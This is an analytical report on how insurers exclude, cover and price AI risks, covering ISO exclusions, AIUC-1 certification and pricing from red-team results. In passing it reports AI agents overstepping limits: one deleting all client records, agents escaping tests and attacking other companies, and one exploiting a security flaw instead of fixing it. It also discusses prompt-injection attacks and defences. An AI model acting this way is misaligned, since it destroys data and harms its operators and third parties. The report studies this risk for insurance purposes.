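Cover is called silent when a policy does not mention AI but may still pay for losses it causes. For example, a policy that pays for stolen customer records may pay whether the thief guessed a password or tricked a chatbot. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

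Insurers dislike silent cover because they have not charged for it. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Security failures probably account for few of these lawsuits. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists the largest categories as patent claims (11.9%), copyright claims (11.2%) and personal injury claims such as privacy violations (10.2%).

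Insurers also worry about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause will produce claims from many policyholders at once. Insurance normally works because few policyholders have a fire in the same week, but a flaw in a popular AI model could affect thousands of them on the same day. Infosecurity Magazine reports an Aon executive's view that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error.

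Joe Lam of the data company Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". On this view, a business that uses AI is better off with a policy that excludes AI than with no policy.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, disagrees. In Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, its executives argue that most AI risks are versions of risks insurers already cover, and that nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. They also point out that there have been very few claims so far. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so it has a commercial reason to resist exclusions, but its point about causes is strong. If an employee uses AI to draft half of a faulty report, it may be impossible to tell which half caused the client's loss.

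### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of Verisk, writes standard policy wording that much of the American market uses. It published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Each is an optional endorsement, a clause that an insurer can add to a policy. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for other types of policy.

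| Exclusion | Policies it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | general liability | bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | general liability | only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | products and completed work | bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
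| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | directors' and officers', professional, and fiduciary liability | claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

All three Insurance Services Office (ISO) forms define generative AI the same way. The definition in CG 40 48, in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), includes any machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", and lists text, images, audio, video and code only as examples. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes generative AI from systems that process data and make decisions. The word "responses" makes that distinction less clear, because an insurer could argue that a fraud detector's yes or no is also a response.

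The phrase "arising out of" is also broad, because AI does not have to be the only cause of a loss, or even the main one. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

CG 40 47 would change fairly little for the shop with the refund agent, because general liability insurance was already unlikely to pay for false refunds. The form matters more to a company whose AI can injure or defame people. Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could remove a smaller company's cover for a lawsuit over a false AI summary like the one in the Wolf River case.

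Berkley's exclusion goes much further because it applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", not only by the policyholder, as Independent Agent quotes it. If criminals used a deepfake to steal $5 million from a company and investors sued the directors for weak payment controls, Berkley could argue that the claim arose from the use of AI, even if the company owned none. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* says the wording is meant for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary policies, so it would not affect a company's cyber policy.

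### How many insurers use the exclusions?

Insurers generally have to file new wording with state regulators before adding it to standard policies. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but does not show that the insurer has used it.

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were already in force. The records come from 49 states and the District of Columbia, an average of about 80 each. One insurance group can account for many of them because it can file for several subsidiaries in every state. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), describes these records as policies, but the article gives no count of policies.

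W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to exclude AI by April, using either ISO's forms or their own. AIG has said it has no plans to use the exclusion. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, as many insurers do. Regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, according to a report cited by CSIS.

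There is little evidence that insurers are using these exclusions. Haynes Boone, a law firm, quotes one from a real policy for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder, so at least one insurer has done more than file an exclusion. Lam said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting ISO's forms. Before the forms took effect, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. No published figures confirm this, and Testudo gains if companies believe they have lost their cover.

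Customers may slow the adoption of AI exclusions. In October 2026, Marsh wrote to leading insurers that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, according to Insurance Journal. No leading court case has yet settled how far the exclusions reach.

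### Policies that cover AI expressly

Affirmative cover names AI losses in the policy. Some insurers add it to an existing policy, and others sell it separately.

| Product | What it covers | Highest limit | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | a model performing below an agreed level | $50 million | pays on measured performance |
| Armilla | underperformance, invented answers and breaches of regulations | $25 million | avoids medical diagnosis and mental health |
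| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents | $50 million | requires certification |
| Testudo | other people's claims over generative AI output | – | launched for users of AI, not its developers |
| Cowbell, from 1 January 2027 | a defined "AI Incident" | – | small and medium-sized American businesses |
| AXA XL cyber endorsement | poisoned training data, infringed usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | – | only companies with their own generative models |

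The event that triggers payment matters at least as much as the policy's limit. Munich Re and its client agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the model does worse. Suppose the shop's agent handles 50,000 requests a year and the agreed error rate is 1%, or 500 errors. If an attacker obtains one false refund of $10,000, the error rate hardly changes and Munich Re probably doesn't pay. This kind of trigger suits the unreliability that a performance evaluation measures, but not a rare and expensive attack.

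Testudo's policy is "claims-made", so it covers claims that other people bring during the policy period. According to Independent Agent, the policy lists financial loss, defamation, copyright infringement, injury, property damage and the disclosure of protected information. The shop could use it if a customer sued over leaked data, but not to recover its own losses from false refunds.

Cowbell's policy most closely matches the security failures of AI agents. National Law Review reports that it will cover losses caused by agents that exceed their authority, act without required approval or expose data. It can pay for misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges and "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to an AI model and the company is billed for their use. It also covers claims by third parties.

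Several cyber insurers have added endorsements confirming that they treat a security failure caused by AI like any other security failure, and a payment made on deepfaked instructions as transfer fraud. CFC, another insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, according to CSIS. AXA XL's endorsement excludes companies that only use outside services such as ChatGPT, and so most shops with a chatbot.

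A policy may also pay less for an AI loss than its headline limit, because many endorsements have a sublimit, a lower cap for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of $5 million of cyber insurance that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. Under that policy, a company with a $2 million AI loss would bear at least $1.5 million itself. Some insurers also refuse to pay when one AI failure affects many customers at once, so losses from a flaw in a popular model could be the largest and also the least insured.

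The market for AI insurance is still small. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) cites a Deloitte projection that premiums could reach $4.8 billion a year by 2032, about a third the size of the 2025 cyber insurance market. Munich Re's head of AI insurance thinks the AI market could eventually become larger than the cyber market.

### When an agent deletes a client's records

Suppose a software company stores a client's booking records and uses an AI agent to remove duplicates, so the agent has valid credentials to edit and delete them. The agent deletes all the records, much as an agent did at PocketOS. Nobody has broken in. The company spends $60,000 rebuilding the records and loses $40,000 of income, and the client claims $200,000.

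The company would probably try its cyber insurer first. Most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. But the company deliberately gave this agent access. The company could argue that deleting every record went beyond what it had authorised, and the insurer could reply that the credentials were valid and the agent used them as the system allowed.

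Coverage could depend on how a policy defines a "user", and CSIS describes advice to security chiefs to check this definition. If a user has to be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an AI agent's actions at all. The company's best chance of coverage is a clause in some cyber policies that covers accidental system failures as well as attacks. That clause could pay for the rebuilding and the lost income.

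The client's claim fits the professional liability policy better because the client alleges negligent service. That policy would not normally pay the company's own costs, and with an exclusion like Berkley's, it would not cover the client's claim either. General liability insurance is unlikely to pay even without the CG 40 47 exclusion, since standard policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property.

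To cover the whole loss, a policy would need a trigger that does not require an intruder, such as "loss or alteration of data by the policyholder's AI system, including through access the policyholder had granted". Cowbell's trigger for agents that exceed their authority comes close to this. The policy would also have to pay both the company's own costs and the client's claim, have a high enough limit, and contain no AI exclusion.

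The table assumes a deductible of $25,000 and that the cyber policy requires an intruder.

| The company's other cover | Insurer pays | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability policy that excludes AI | $0 | $300,000 |
| AI endorsement for all three costs, with a $150,000 sublimit | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Professional liability policy that does not mention AI | $175,000 | $125,000 |
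| AI policy for all three costs, with a $1 million limit | $275,000 | $25,000 |

The third row assumes that the insurer accepts the claim. With silent cover, the company might have to sue to get its $175,000.

### How cyber insurers reacted to the agents' escapes

This problem became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. In August, Reuters reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies. They had to work out whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker, and who is liable for what it does. They were mostly clarifying existing wording.

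Coverage depends partly on whether the loss was caused by another company's AI or the policyholder's own. Hugging Face had not given OpenAI's agents permission to enter its systems, so its loss resembles an ordinary break-in. A cyber policy could cover it unless the wording requires a human attacker. Coverage is harder to determine when a company's own agent causes the harm. Reuters gives the example of an agent that is asked to fix security flaws but instead exploits one and exposes sensitive data.

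Insurers have also begun to distinguish AI that people supervise from AI that runs with little or no oversight, according to Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*. A company that requires a person to approve every deletion might therefore get better terms than one that lets its agent work alone.

Other insurers may soon be able to exclude agents specifically. CSIS reports that ISO confirmed on 10 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. In October, a Verisk spokeswoman said only that it was considering them. Most agents run on models that generate text or code, so CG 40 47 probably applies to them. A separate form would let an insurer exclude agents while still covering a chatbot that only answers questions.

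### What a lack of cover does to the case for testing

A company without cover has more to gain from a test. Suppose the deletion has a 10% chance of happening each year, and a $10,000 test and repair would halve it. The benefit to the company is 5% of whatever share of the $300,000 it would keep:

| The company's cover | Yearly benefit of the test | Benefit minus $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI excluded | $15,000 | $5,000 |
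| AI endorsement with a sublimit | $7,500 | –$2,500 |
| Professional liability policy that pays | $6,250 | –$3,750 |
| Full AI policy | $1,250 | –$8,750 |

On these figures, only the company with the exclusion should buy the test, although the test prevents the same $15,000 of expected loss in every row. That company would have less reason to buy it if it had only $100,000 to lose, because it would go bankrupt before paying the whole bill and the client would bear the rest. The test would then be worth only $5,000 to the company.

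Silent cover can lead to the worst decision about testing. A company that believes it is fully covered values the test at $1,250 and skips it. If the insurer then successfully disputes the claim, the company bears a $300,000 loss. Had it known it wasn't covered, it would have paid for the test to make that loss less likely.

Directors have a more personal reason to ask about testing if their policy contains Berkley's exclusion. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion extends to a company's policies and procedures on AI and to breaches of its legal duties in using AI. Directors sued by investors for neglecting AI security might therefore have to pay for their own defence if the company could not.

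But testing does not improve a company's coverage if the exclusion applies regardless. ISO's forms make no exception for a company that has hired a red team and fixed every flaw the team found. After testing, the software company still has a 5% chance each year of losing $300,000, and its existing insurers will not cover that risk at any price. If an insurer lifted the exclusion after a good test result, the company would have a second reason to pay for a test.

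## How do insurers use security tests to accept and price AI risks?

The specialist insurers that sell AI cover use tests to decide which systems to insure and to estimate what claims will cost. Ordinary cyber insurers mostly rely on questionnaires, and there is little sign that they require adversarial testing of AI.

### Why insurers can't rely on past claims

Cyber insurers find losses caused by AI hard to price because there is relatively little claims history, according to Reuters. A motor insurer, by contrast, can look up how often drivers of a given age crash and what the repairs cost. The AI claims history is also incomplete because companies write off many small losses without their insurers ever seeing them, says Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Underwriting Superintelligence*.

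More claims data would help insurers, but it would quickly go out of date. Dattani points out that an insurer using historical AI data would be designing a product for the systems that came before large language models. Those systems could not send emails or pay refunds by themselves.

An insurer that can't tell safe products from dangerous ones also faces what insurers call adverse selection, in which safer customers leave and riskier ones stay. Suppose half of its applicants have expected losses of $5,000 a year and the other half $25,000. If it charges everyone $15,000, the safer companies have good reason to go elsewhere. If they do, the insurer is left collecting $15,000 premiums from customers with expected losses of $25,000 each.

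An underwriter can start to separate the two groups by asking whether an agent deals with customers, whether it takes actions or only recommends them, and who in the company is responsible for it. Trout and colleagues also suggest asking whether that person knows the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An attacker who plants an instruction in an email then can't use the same agent both to find customer records and to send them out.

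Insurers can use tests to check applicants' answers. Trout and colleagues recommend performance evaluations, red teaming, chaos testing and benchmarks. In chaos testing, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. Benchmarks are standard tests that give comparable scores for different models. Trout and colleagues consider them useful for sorting applicants but too general to price a particular product.

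### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues propose this formula, slightly reworded here:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next three adjust it for the system's safeguards, the industry it works in, and the chance that one fault will hit many policyholders at once. The table applies the formula to a shop's refund agent, using invented values.

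| Term | Source of the number | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | records of how much the shop uses the agent | 50,000 requests a year |
| Probability | performance evaluation | 2 costly mistakes in 10,000 simulated requests |
| Severity | past incidents and red teaming | $1,500 a mistake |
| System | review of safeguards | 0.8, because a separate program enforces refund limits |
| Sector | the insurer's judgement | 0.9 for retail |
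| Accumulation | the insurer's judgement | 1.25 |
| Profit margin | the insurer's choice | 25%, which also has to cover its running costs |

1. The insurer expects 10 costly mistakes a year, or $15,000 in losses.
2. The three adjustments reduce this to $13,500.
3. Dividing by 0.75 gives a premium of $18,000.

A red team mainly helps insurers estimate severity, by showing how bad a failure could get. Suppose the red team gets the agent to export all the shop's customer records, a breach that would cost $2 million. If the insurer thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year that a criminal will do the same, the expected annual loss rises by $10,000 and the premium rises from $18,000 to $30,000. If the shop then removes the agent's access to bulk records and a retest confirms the fix, the premium returns to $18,000.

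Neither kind of test can produce the 0.5% figure. A performance evaluation doesn't involve attackers. A red team can show that an attack works and roughly how many attempts it takes, but not how many criminals will try it. The insurer has to estimate that number from claims on ordinary cyber insurance, or guess.

Even the probability of ordinary mistakes is uncertain. If a test of 10,000 requests finds two mistakes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 in 10,000, which would put the premium between $2,200 and $65,000. A test of a million requests that found 200 mistakes would narrow the premium range to between about $15,600 and $20,700. A program can generate a million requests cheaply, but someone has to make sure they resemble what real customers ask.

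Exposure should be easier to measure. Insurers usually estimate it from a company's size or revenue, but Trout and colleagues want model providers to share data on how much each policyholder uses AI, just as some car insurers record how far people drive. A shop with 5,000 requests a year instead of 50,000 would then pay $1,800, and many more small businesses might buy cover at that price.

Trout and colleagues are least confident in the accumulation term. They think the risk is low for now, or that insurers can control it with exclusions, but they expect it to grow as more companies depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has sold this $18,000 policy to 1,000 shops that all use the same model, and a flaw in the model costs each shop $200,000 in one week. The insurer owes $200 million and has collected $18 million, so adding a quarter to each premium would still leave most of the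 loss uncovered.

### Do failed tests predict claims?

Nobody knows yet how well test results predict claims. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn, during an early, labour-intensive stage of the market, which tests are most predictive, but they recommend using test results to set prices now. They argue that a table of old claims would go out of date quickly and would average together products with very different safeguards.

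AIUC's founders treat red-team results as data that insurers can put directly into their pricing models in place of claims data. Rune Kvist, one of the founders, says on The Cognitive Revolution that up to 25% of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round of testing, and that fixes often reduce that rate by 90%.

As in Ebel and Mitra's model of persistent attackers, cutting the success rate of each attempt by 90% can reduce the chance of a breach by much less. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, an attacker who makes 10 independent attempts has a 94% chance of at least one success. Cutting the rate to 2.5% reduces that to 22%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 92% chance. The repairs greatly reduce the risk from casual attackers but barely reduce the risk from patient ones, unless the company also detects and blocks repeated attempts.

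Attackers also change their methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human red teamers got past essentially every defence they faced. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, an investor in AIUC, asked the company's founders about the paper. Kvist replied that there is no neat rule for when to stop testing. AIUC runs several rounds, adds new attacks every quarter and stops when further confidence would cost more than customers will pay. That is a sensible way to run a testing business, but it leaves an insurer unsure how far to rely on a low failure rate.

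Insurers could learn whether security test scores predict losses by comparing policyholders' scores with their later claims. But an insurer that rejects products with bad scores, or requires repairs first, never sees the claims those products would have produced. The products it insures will mostly have good scores, which makes it hard to tell whether products with bad scores produce more claims.

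### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for AI agents, first published in 2025. It has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society.

Some of AIUC-1's controls are tests. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company must have an adversarial testing programme that includes prompt injection, and outsiders must test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, invented answers and unauthorised tool use. Other controls are written plans, such as a plan for what the company will do if the agent leaks data. For catastrophic misuse, a company can either put guardrails in place or document them.

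The Cloud Security Alliance, Schellman and AIUC's founders describe different parts of the process, which together go roughly like this:

1. AIUC compares the company's current practice with the standard and quotes a price.
2. AIUC helps the company fill the gaps, for example by rewriting policies or adding technical safeguards.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents.
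4. An accredited auditor collects evidence that the company meets the standard and writes a report.
5. AIUC issues a certificate, which lasts 12 months as long as the company keeps up the quarterly tests.

Schellman was the first accredited auditor. Another firm, Sensiba, has provisional accreditation while AIUC checks the firm's first audit. Some descriptions, such as Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), wrongly say the auditor is responsible for the testing. Schellman's own announcement says AIUC does it.

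AIUC's founders say the price is five to six figures a year, depending on the product's size and complexity. A company that already manages its AI carefully may need five to ten weeks. One of AIUC's large customers spent only a few hours of its engineers' time, while a start-up with two or three employees needed much more help.

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent, tools and data the audit includes. A shop buying a certified refund agent should check that the audit covered the version it is buying, with the same connections. It should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Mindgard, which sells testing software, adds that AIUC has not published what happens to a company that fails a quarterly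 test.

A certified company gets a report to show customers and can apply for insurance. According to Insurance Journal, AIUC said at its launch that the cost and availability of its insurance would depend directly on audit results. The certificate and the insurance are sold separately, so a company can buy the certificate just to win over a cautious customer.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents for customer service and sales, announced on 11 February that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 certification. Its agents had been through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

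ElevenLabs' announcement shows that at least one insurer was willing to offer cover based on such tests. It omits the insurer's name and the policy's limit, price and exclusions. It also doesn't include how many of the 5,835 tests the agents failed, before or after repairs, so an outsider can't work out how the results affected the premium.

Even if the agents passed every test and the tests were a fair sample of real use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,950. ElevenLabs' customers have deployed more than three million agents, so at that rate one call to each could produce about 1,500 failures. The evidence for each type of risk is weaker because the 14 categories average only 417 tests each, and zero failures in 417 tests is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.7%.

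The certificate also applies to ElevenLabs' platform, but each customer adds its own instructions, data and connections. ElevenLabs says an agent built on its platform is up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer, whose agent answers property questions, needed four more weeks to get its own certificate.

### Which standards set a pass mark?

Insurers could base their decisions on other standards too. ISO 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which has no connection with the Insurance Services Office that wrote the AI exclusions. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, and the Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR for AI. Trout and colleagues compare all three with AIUC-1:

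| Standard | Can a company get certified? | Is reliability testing required? | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | yes | yes | no |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | no | recommended only | no |
| STAR for AI | yes | yes | no |
| AIUC-1 | yes | yes, every quarter | yes |

Four of the 37 people listed on the report's title page work for AIUC, including the lead author, Kvist and Dattani, although the report's disclaimer gives the number as three. According to the disclaimer, the AIUC employees compared the published texts on the same points, and the other authors reviewed the section. But AIUC employees helped choose those points, and AIUC-1 is the only standard with a "yes" in every column.

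A pass mark matters to an insurer because, without one, a company can meet a testing requirement even if its product does terribly. Trout and colleagues compare this to asking whether a car has brakes instead of how quickly it stops. ISO 42001 only requires a company to define and document its own checks for invented answers. According to Mindgard's comparison, ISO 42001 involves no technical testing. These two descriptions differ mainly on whether checks that a company chooses for itself count as testing.

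In the podcast, Kvist described AIUC-1 as looser than the table suggests. He said much of it concerns disclosure, so that a hospital and a retailer can each decide whether the same result is good enough. An insurer or customer should therefore ask for the scores and pass marks as well as the certificate.

A standard that sets no pass mark can still help an insurer. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to give more attention to NIST's framework than to ISO 42001 when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, because courts have treated the two organisations' older cybersecurity standards that way. Records that follow NIST's framework could therefore make a claim cheaper to defend, even if an insurer can learn little from them about how often the product fails.

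### Should the examiner also sell the insurance?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps companies prepare for the technical tests, runs those tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser reports security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns money when companies get certified, so it has a reason to make the tests easy. Like Scholl, Zeltser draws a comparison with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

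AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would pay if its ratings were wrong, which rating agencies did not do. AIUC is a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of an insurer. The insurer pays the claims, but AIUC's income from the policies depends on how profitable they are. Kvist adds that after large losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business.

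AIUC differs from the rating agencies in this respect, but how much depends on where its money comes from. Suppose AIUC charges a company $100,000 for a certificate and expects to earn $5,000 from insuring it. If AIUC passes a weak product, it keeps the $100,000 and risks only the $5,000 and its reputation. If the company buys no insurance, AIUC loses nothing directly when the product fails. AIUC would have a stronger incentive to be strict if it made most of its money from insurance or had to pay part of each claim.

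Even if the roles were separated, a company that chooses its own independent auditor could look for a lenient one. Trout and colleagues report that, by some estimates, more than 500 firms offer AI assurance in Britain alone, and that the national accreditation body has certified few if any of them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer would risk its own capital on the assessment. On that reasoning, the insurer that pays the claims should choose the tester, or at least be able to reject one.

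AIUC also benefits if insurers and their customers worry about AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry called the warnings in AIUC's 2026 report overblown and part of a push to sell new products. Dattani answered that businesses can't adopt AI unless they know someone has measured and managed the risk.

### Do ordinary cyber insurers require red teaming?

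Sellers of security testing often say that insurers now demand adversarial testing through "AI security riders". Such a rider, or endorsement, would make cover for AI losses depend on the policyholder's testing. If these riders were common, most companies with cyber insurance would have to test their AI systems whether or not they thought it worthwhile.

Advice from within the insurance industry suggests that insurers do not commonly require security tests of AI systems. Trout and colleagues, who include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, urge insurers to "encourage or require" regular red teaming and ask industry bodies to write model application forms for AI. Neither recommendation would be necessary if insurers already had a standard requirement.

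After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Mondaq published guidance for insurers that lists questions to ask when a company buys or renews a policy. The questions cover who is accountable for each AI system, what limits the system's access, what the company's written rules prohibit and how the company deals with AI tools that staff use without permission. None of the questions covers whether anyone has attacked the system. The guidance warns that companies with poor controls may face higher premiums or exclusions, but a company could answer every question well without buying a security test.

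A rider is a written clause, so the claim is easy to check in a particular case. A company that hears it from a salesperson can ask for the insurer's name and the rider's wording, and ask its own broker whether its policy has a similar clause.

By contrast, the specialist insurer AIUC makes certification, which includes adversarial testing, a condition of its cover. Armilla, another specialist, evaluates a model before insuring it and pays if the model later performs worse than expected. For example, its policy could cover the resulting losses if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla has a strong reason to make its evaluation realistic, because if the evaluation were too easy, it would overestimate the model's future performance and pay more claims. But as with Munich Re's policy, a good accuracy score reveals little about whether an attacker could steal data.

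### Discounts for good security

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, such as a second proof of identity at login, monitoring of computers for intruders and reliable backups. Nuclear insurers have long varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. This is closer to pricing by test because an engineer inspects the particular plant, whereas cyber insurers mostly give discounts for protections they already know to look for.

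A premium discount can solve the problem in the earlier refund agent example, where the insured shop refused a $70,000 test because it had only $50,000 at stake, although its insurer stood to lose $390,000. If the insurer had cut the premium by $25,000 for testing, the test would have been worth $75,000 to the shop, which would have bought it. The insurer would have given up $25,000 to avoid a $390,000 claim.

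That example assumed that the incident was certain and the test would prevent it. Real discounts are smaller relative to the price of a test. On a $30,000 premium, a 25% discount saves $7,500 a year, which is less than the price of the cheapest AIUC-1 certificate. A 25% discount covers a $50,000 test by itself only if the premium is at least $200,000. For most companies, a discount can only add to the other reasons for testing.

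Insurers could also vary discounts by the type of safeguard. Some defences against prompt injection look for suspicious wording, which a creative attacker can disguise. Others, such as the CaMeL design, keep untrusted data separate from the instructions that control the agent, which blocks certain attacks however they are worded. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should charge companies less if they use the second type. They also favour lower prices for companies that let testers see more of the system, since a tester who sees only the chat window will miss more.

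A public scoring system could make such discounts more predictable. US property insurers already use one for fire risk. The Insurance Services Office scores each community's fire service, water supply and emergency communications on a scale from 0 to 105.5, and insurers charge lower premiums for buildings in better-protected places. A similar score for AI agents could combine test results with the quality of their safeguards and monitoring. A company could then see how much a repair would save it on insurance before paying for the repair. But the weights in the score would be guesswork until insurers know which test results predict claims.

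### When a company misstates its security

Trout and colleagues say that applicants often answer security questionnaires incorrectly, either because they misunderstand a question or lie. An insurer may not discover an incorrect answer until it investigates a claim, when the policyholder most needs the cover.

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers that it required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for remote access and administrators' accounts. Criminals attacked the company with ransomware in May 2022. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), the insurer alleged that the company had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not its servers. Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed. The company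 agreed within about two months, so it had no cover for the attack, and the court never ruled on the disputed facts.

Questions about AI testing will be easier to get wrong. Suppose an application asks, "Do you test your AI systems for prompt injection before release?" A shop tested its refund agent in January, connected it to the company's email in March and fills in the form in April. It could honestly answer yes, even though nobody has tested the email connection, which a criminal later uses. A safer answer would give the date of the test, the version and connections it covered, and any serious flaws that remain. The insurer might charge a higher premium, but it would have a much weaker case for rescinding the policy.

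The penalty for a mistake depends on the law that governs the policy. In some American states, an insurer can rescind a policy over an innocent misstatement if it mattered to the insurer's decision. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can refuse all claims if a business misled it deliberately or recklessly. If the mistake was only careless and the insurer would still have sold the policy at a higher price, it can reduce the payout in proportion. In the earlier example, the shop might have paid a premium of $18,000 when an accurate answer would have made it $30,000. The insurer could then pay 60% of a $2 million claim, and the shop would have to cover the remaining $800,000.

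## Does insurance make companies more careful?

Insurance can make companies more careful, but it often doesn't. An insured company has less reason to prevent a loss, so an insurer has to push for precautions just to undo that effect. Insurers have done this well for nuclear plants and electrical goods. Their record is mixed in cyber insurance, the type most similar to AI insurance. Insurance for AI agents is too new to have much of a track record.

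### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that in some fields insurers could create better safety incentives than governments do, because insurers are better at gathering the necessary information. An insurer sees thousands of claims and loses money if it misjudges which precautions work. In *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, they add that governments do not pay regulators by results.

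Some historical evidence suggests that insurance makes companies more careful. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, and how American car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. However, other factors also made cars and factories safer over those decades. Trout also works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

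Two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, argued in 2022 that insurers seldom make companies more careful. In their view, most of what insurers do about safety only limits the carelessness that insurance encourages. A deductible, for example, gives a company a reason to prevent losses because it has to pay part of them.

Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that competition discourages insurers from spending money on their clients' safety. Suppose an insurer pays $20,000 for a client's security test, which reduces expected claims by $15,000 a year for two years. If the client stays, the insurer gains $10,000. If the client leaves after a year for a rival with a lower premium, the insurer loses $5,000 and the rival benefits from the lower expected claims in the second year.

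Insurers make more effort when a single policy is large. People in the industry say that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Big clients also tend to choose an insurer partly for its safety advice. A shop that wants $1 million of cover for its refund agent will probably get a standard form.

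### Moral hazard and Trout's test

Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. One example is the insured shop that refused a $70,000 test because it had only $50,000 at stake.

Trout judges whether insurance reduces harm by comparing an insured company with the same company uninsured. Insurance passes this test only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the company's reduced care causes. The table shows invented figures for a company that could suffer a $1 million breach.

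| Situation | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 5% | $50,000 |
| Insured, and the insurer does nothing | 7% | $70,000 |
| Insured, and the insurer requires a few basic controls | 6% | $60,000 |
| Insured, and the insurer also pays for tests and monitoring | 4% | $40,000 |

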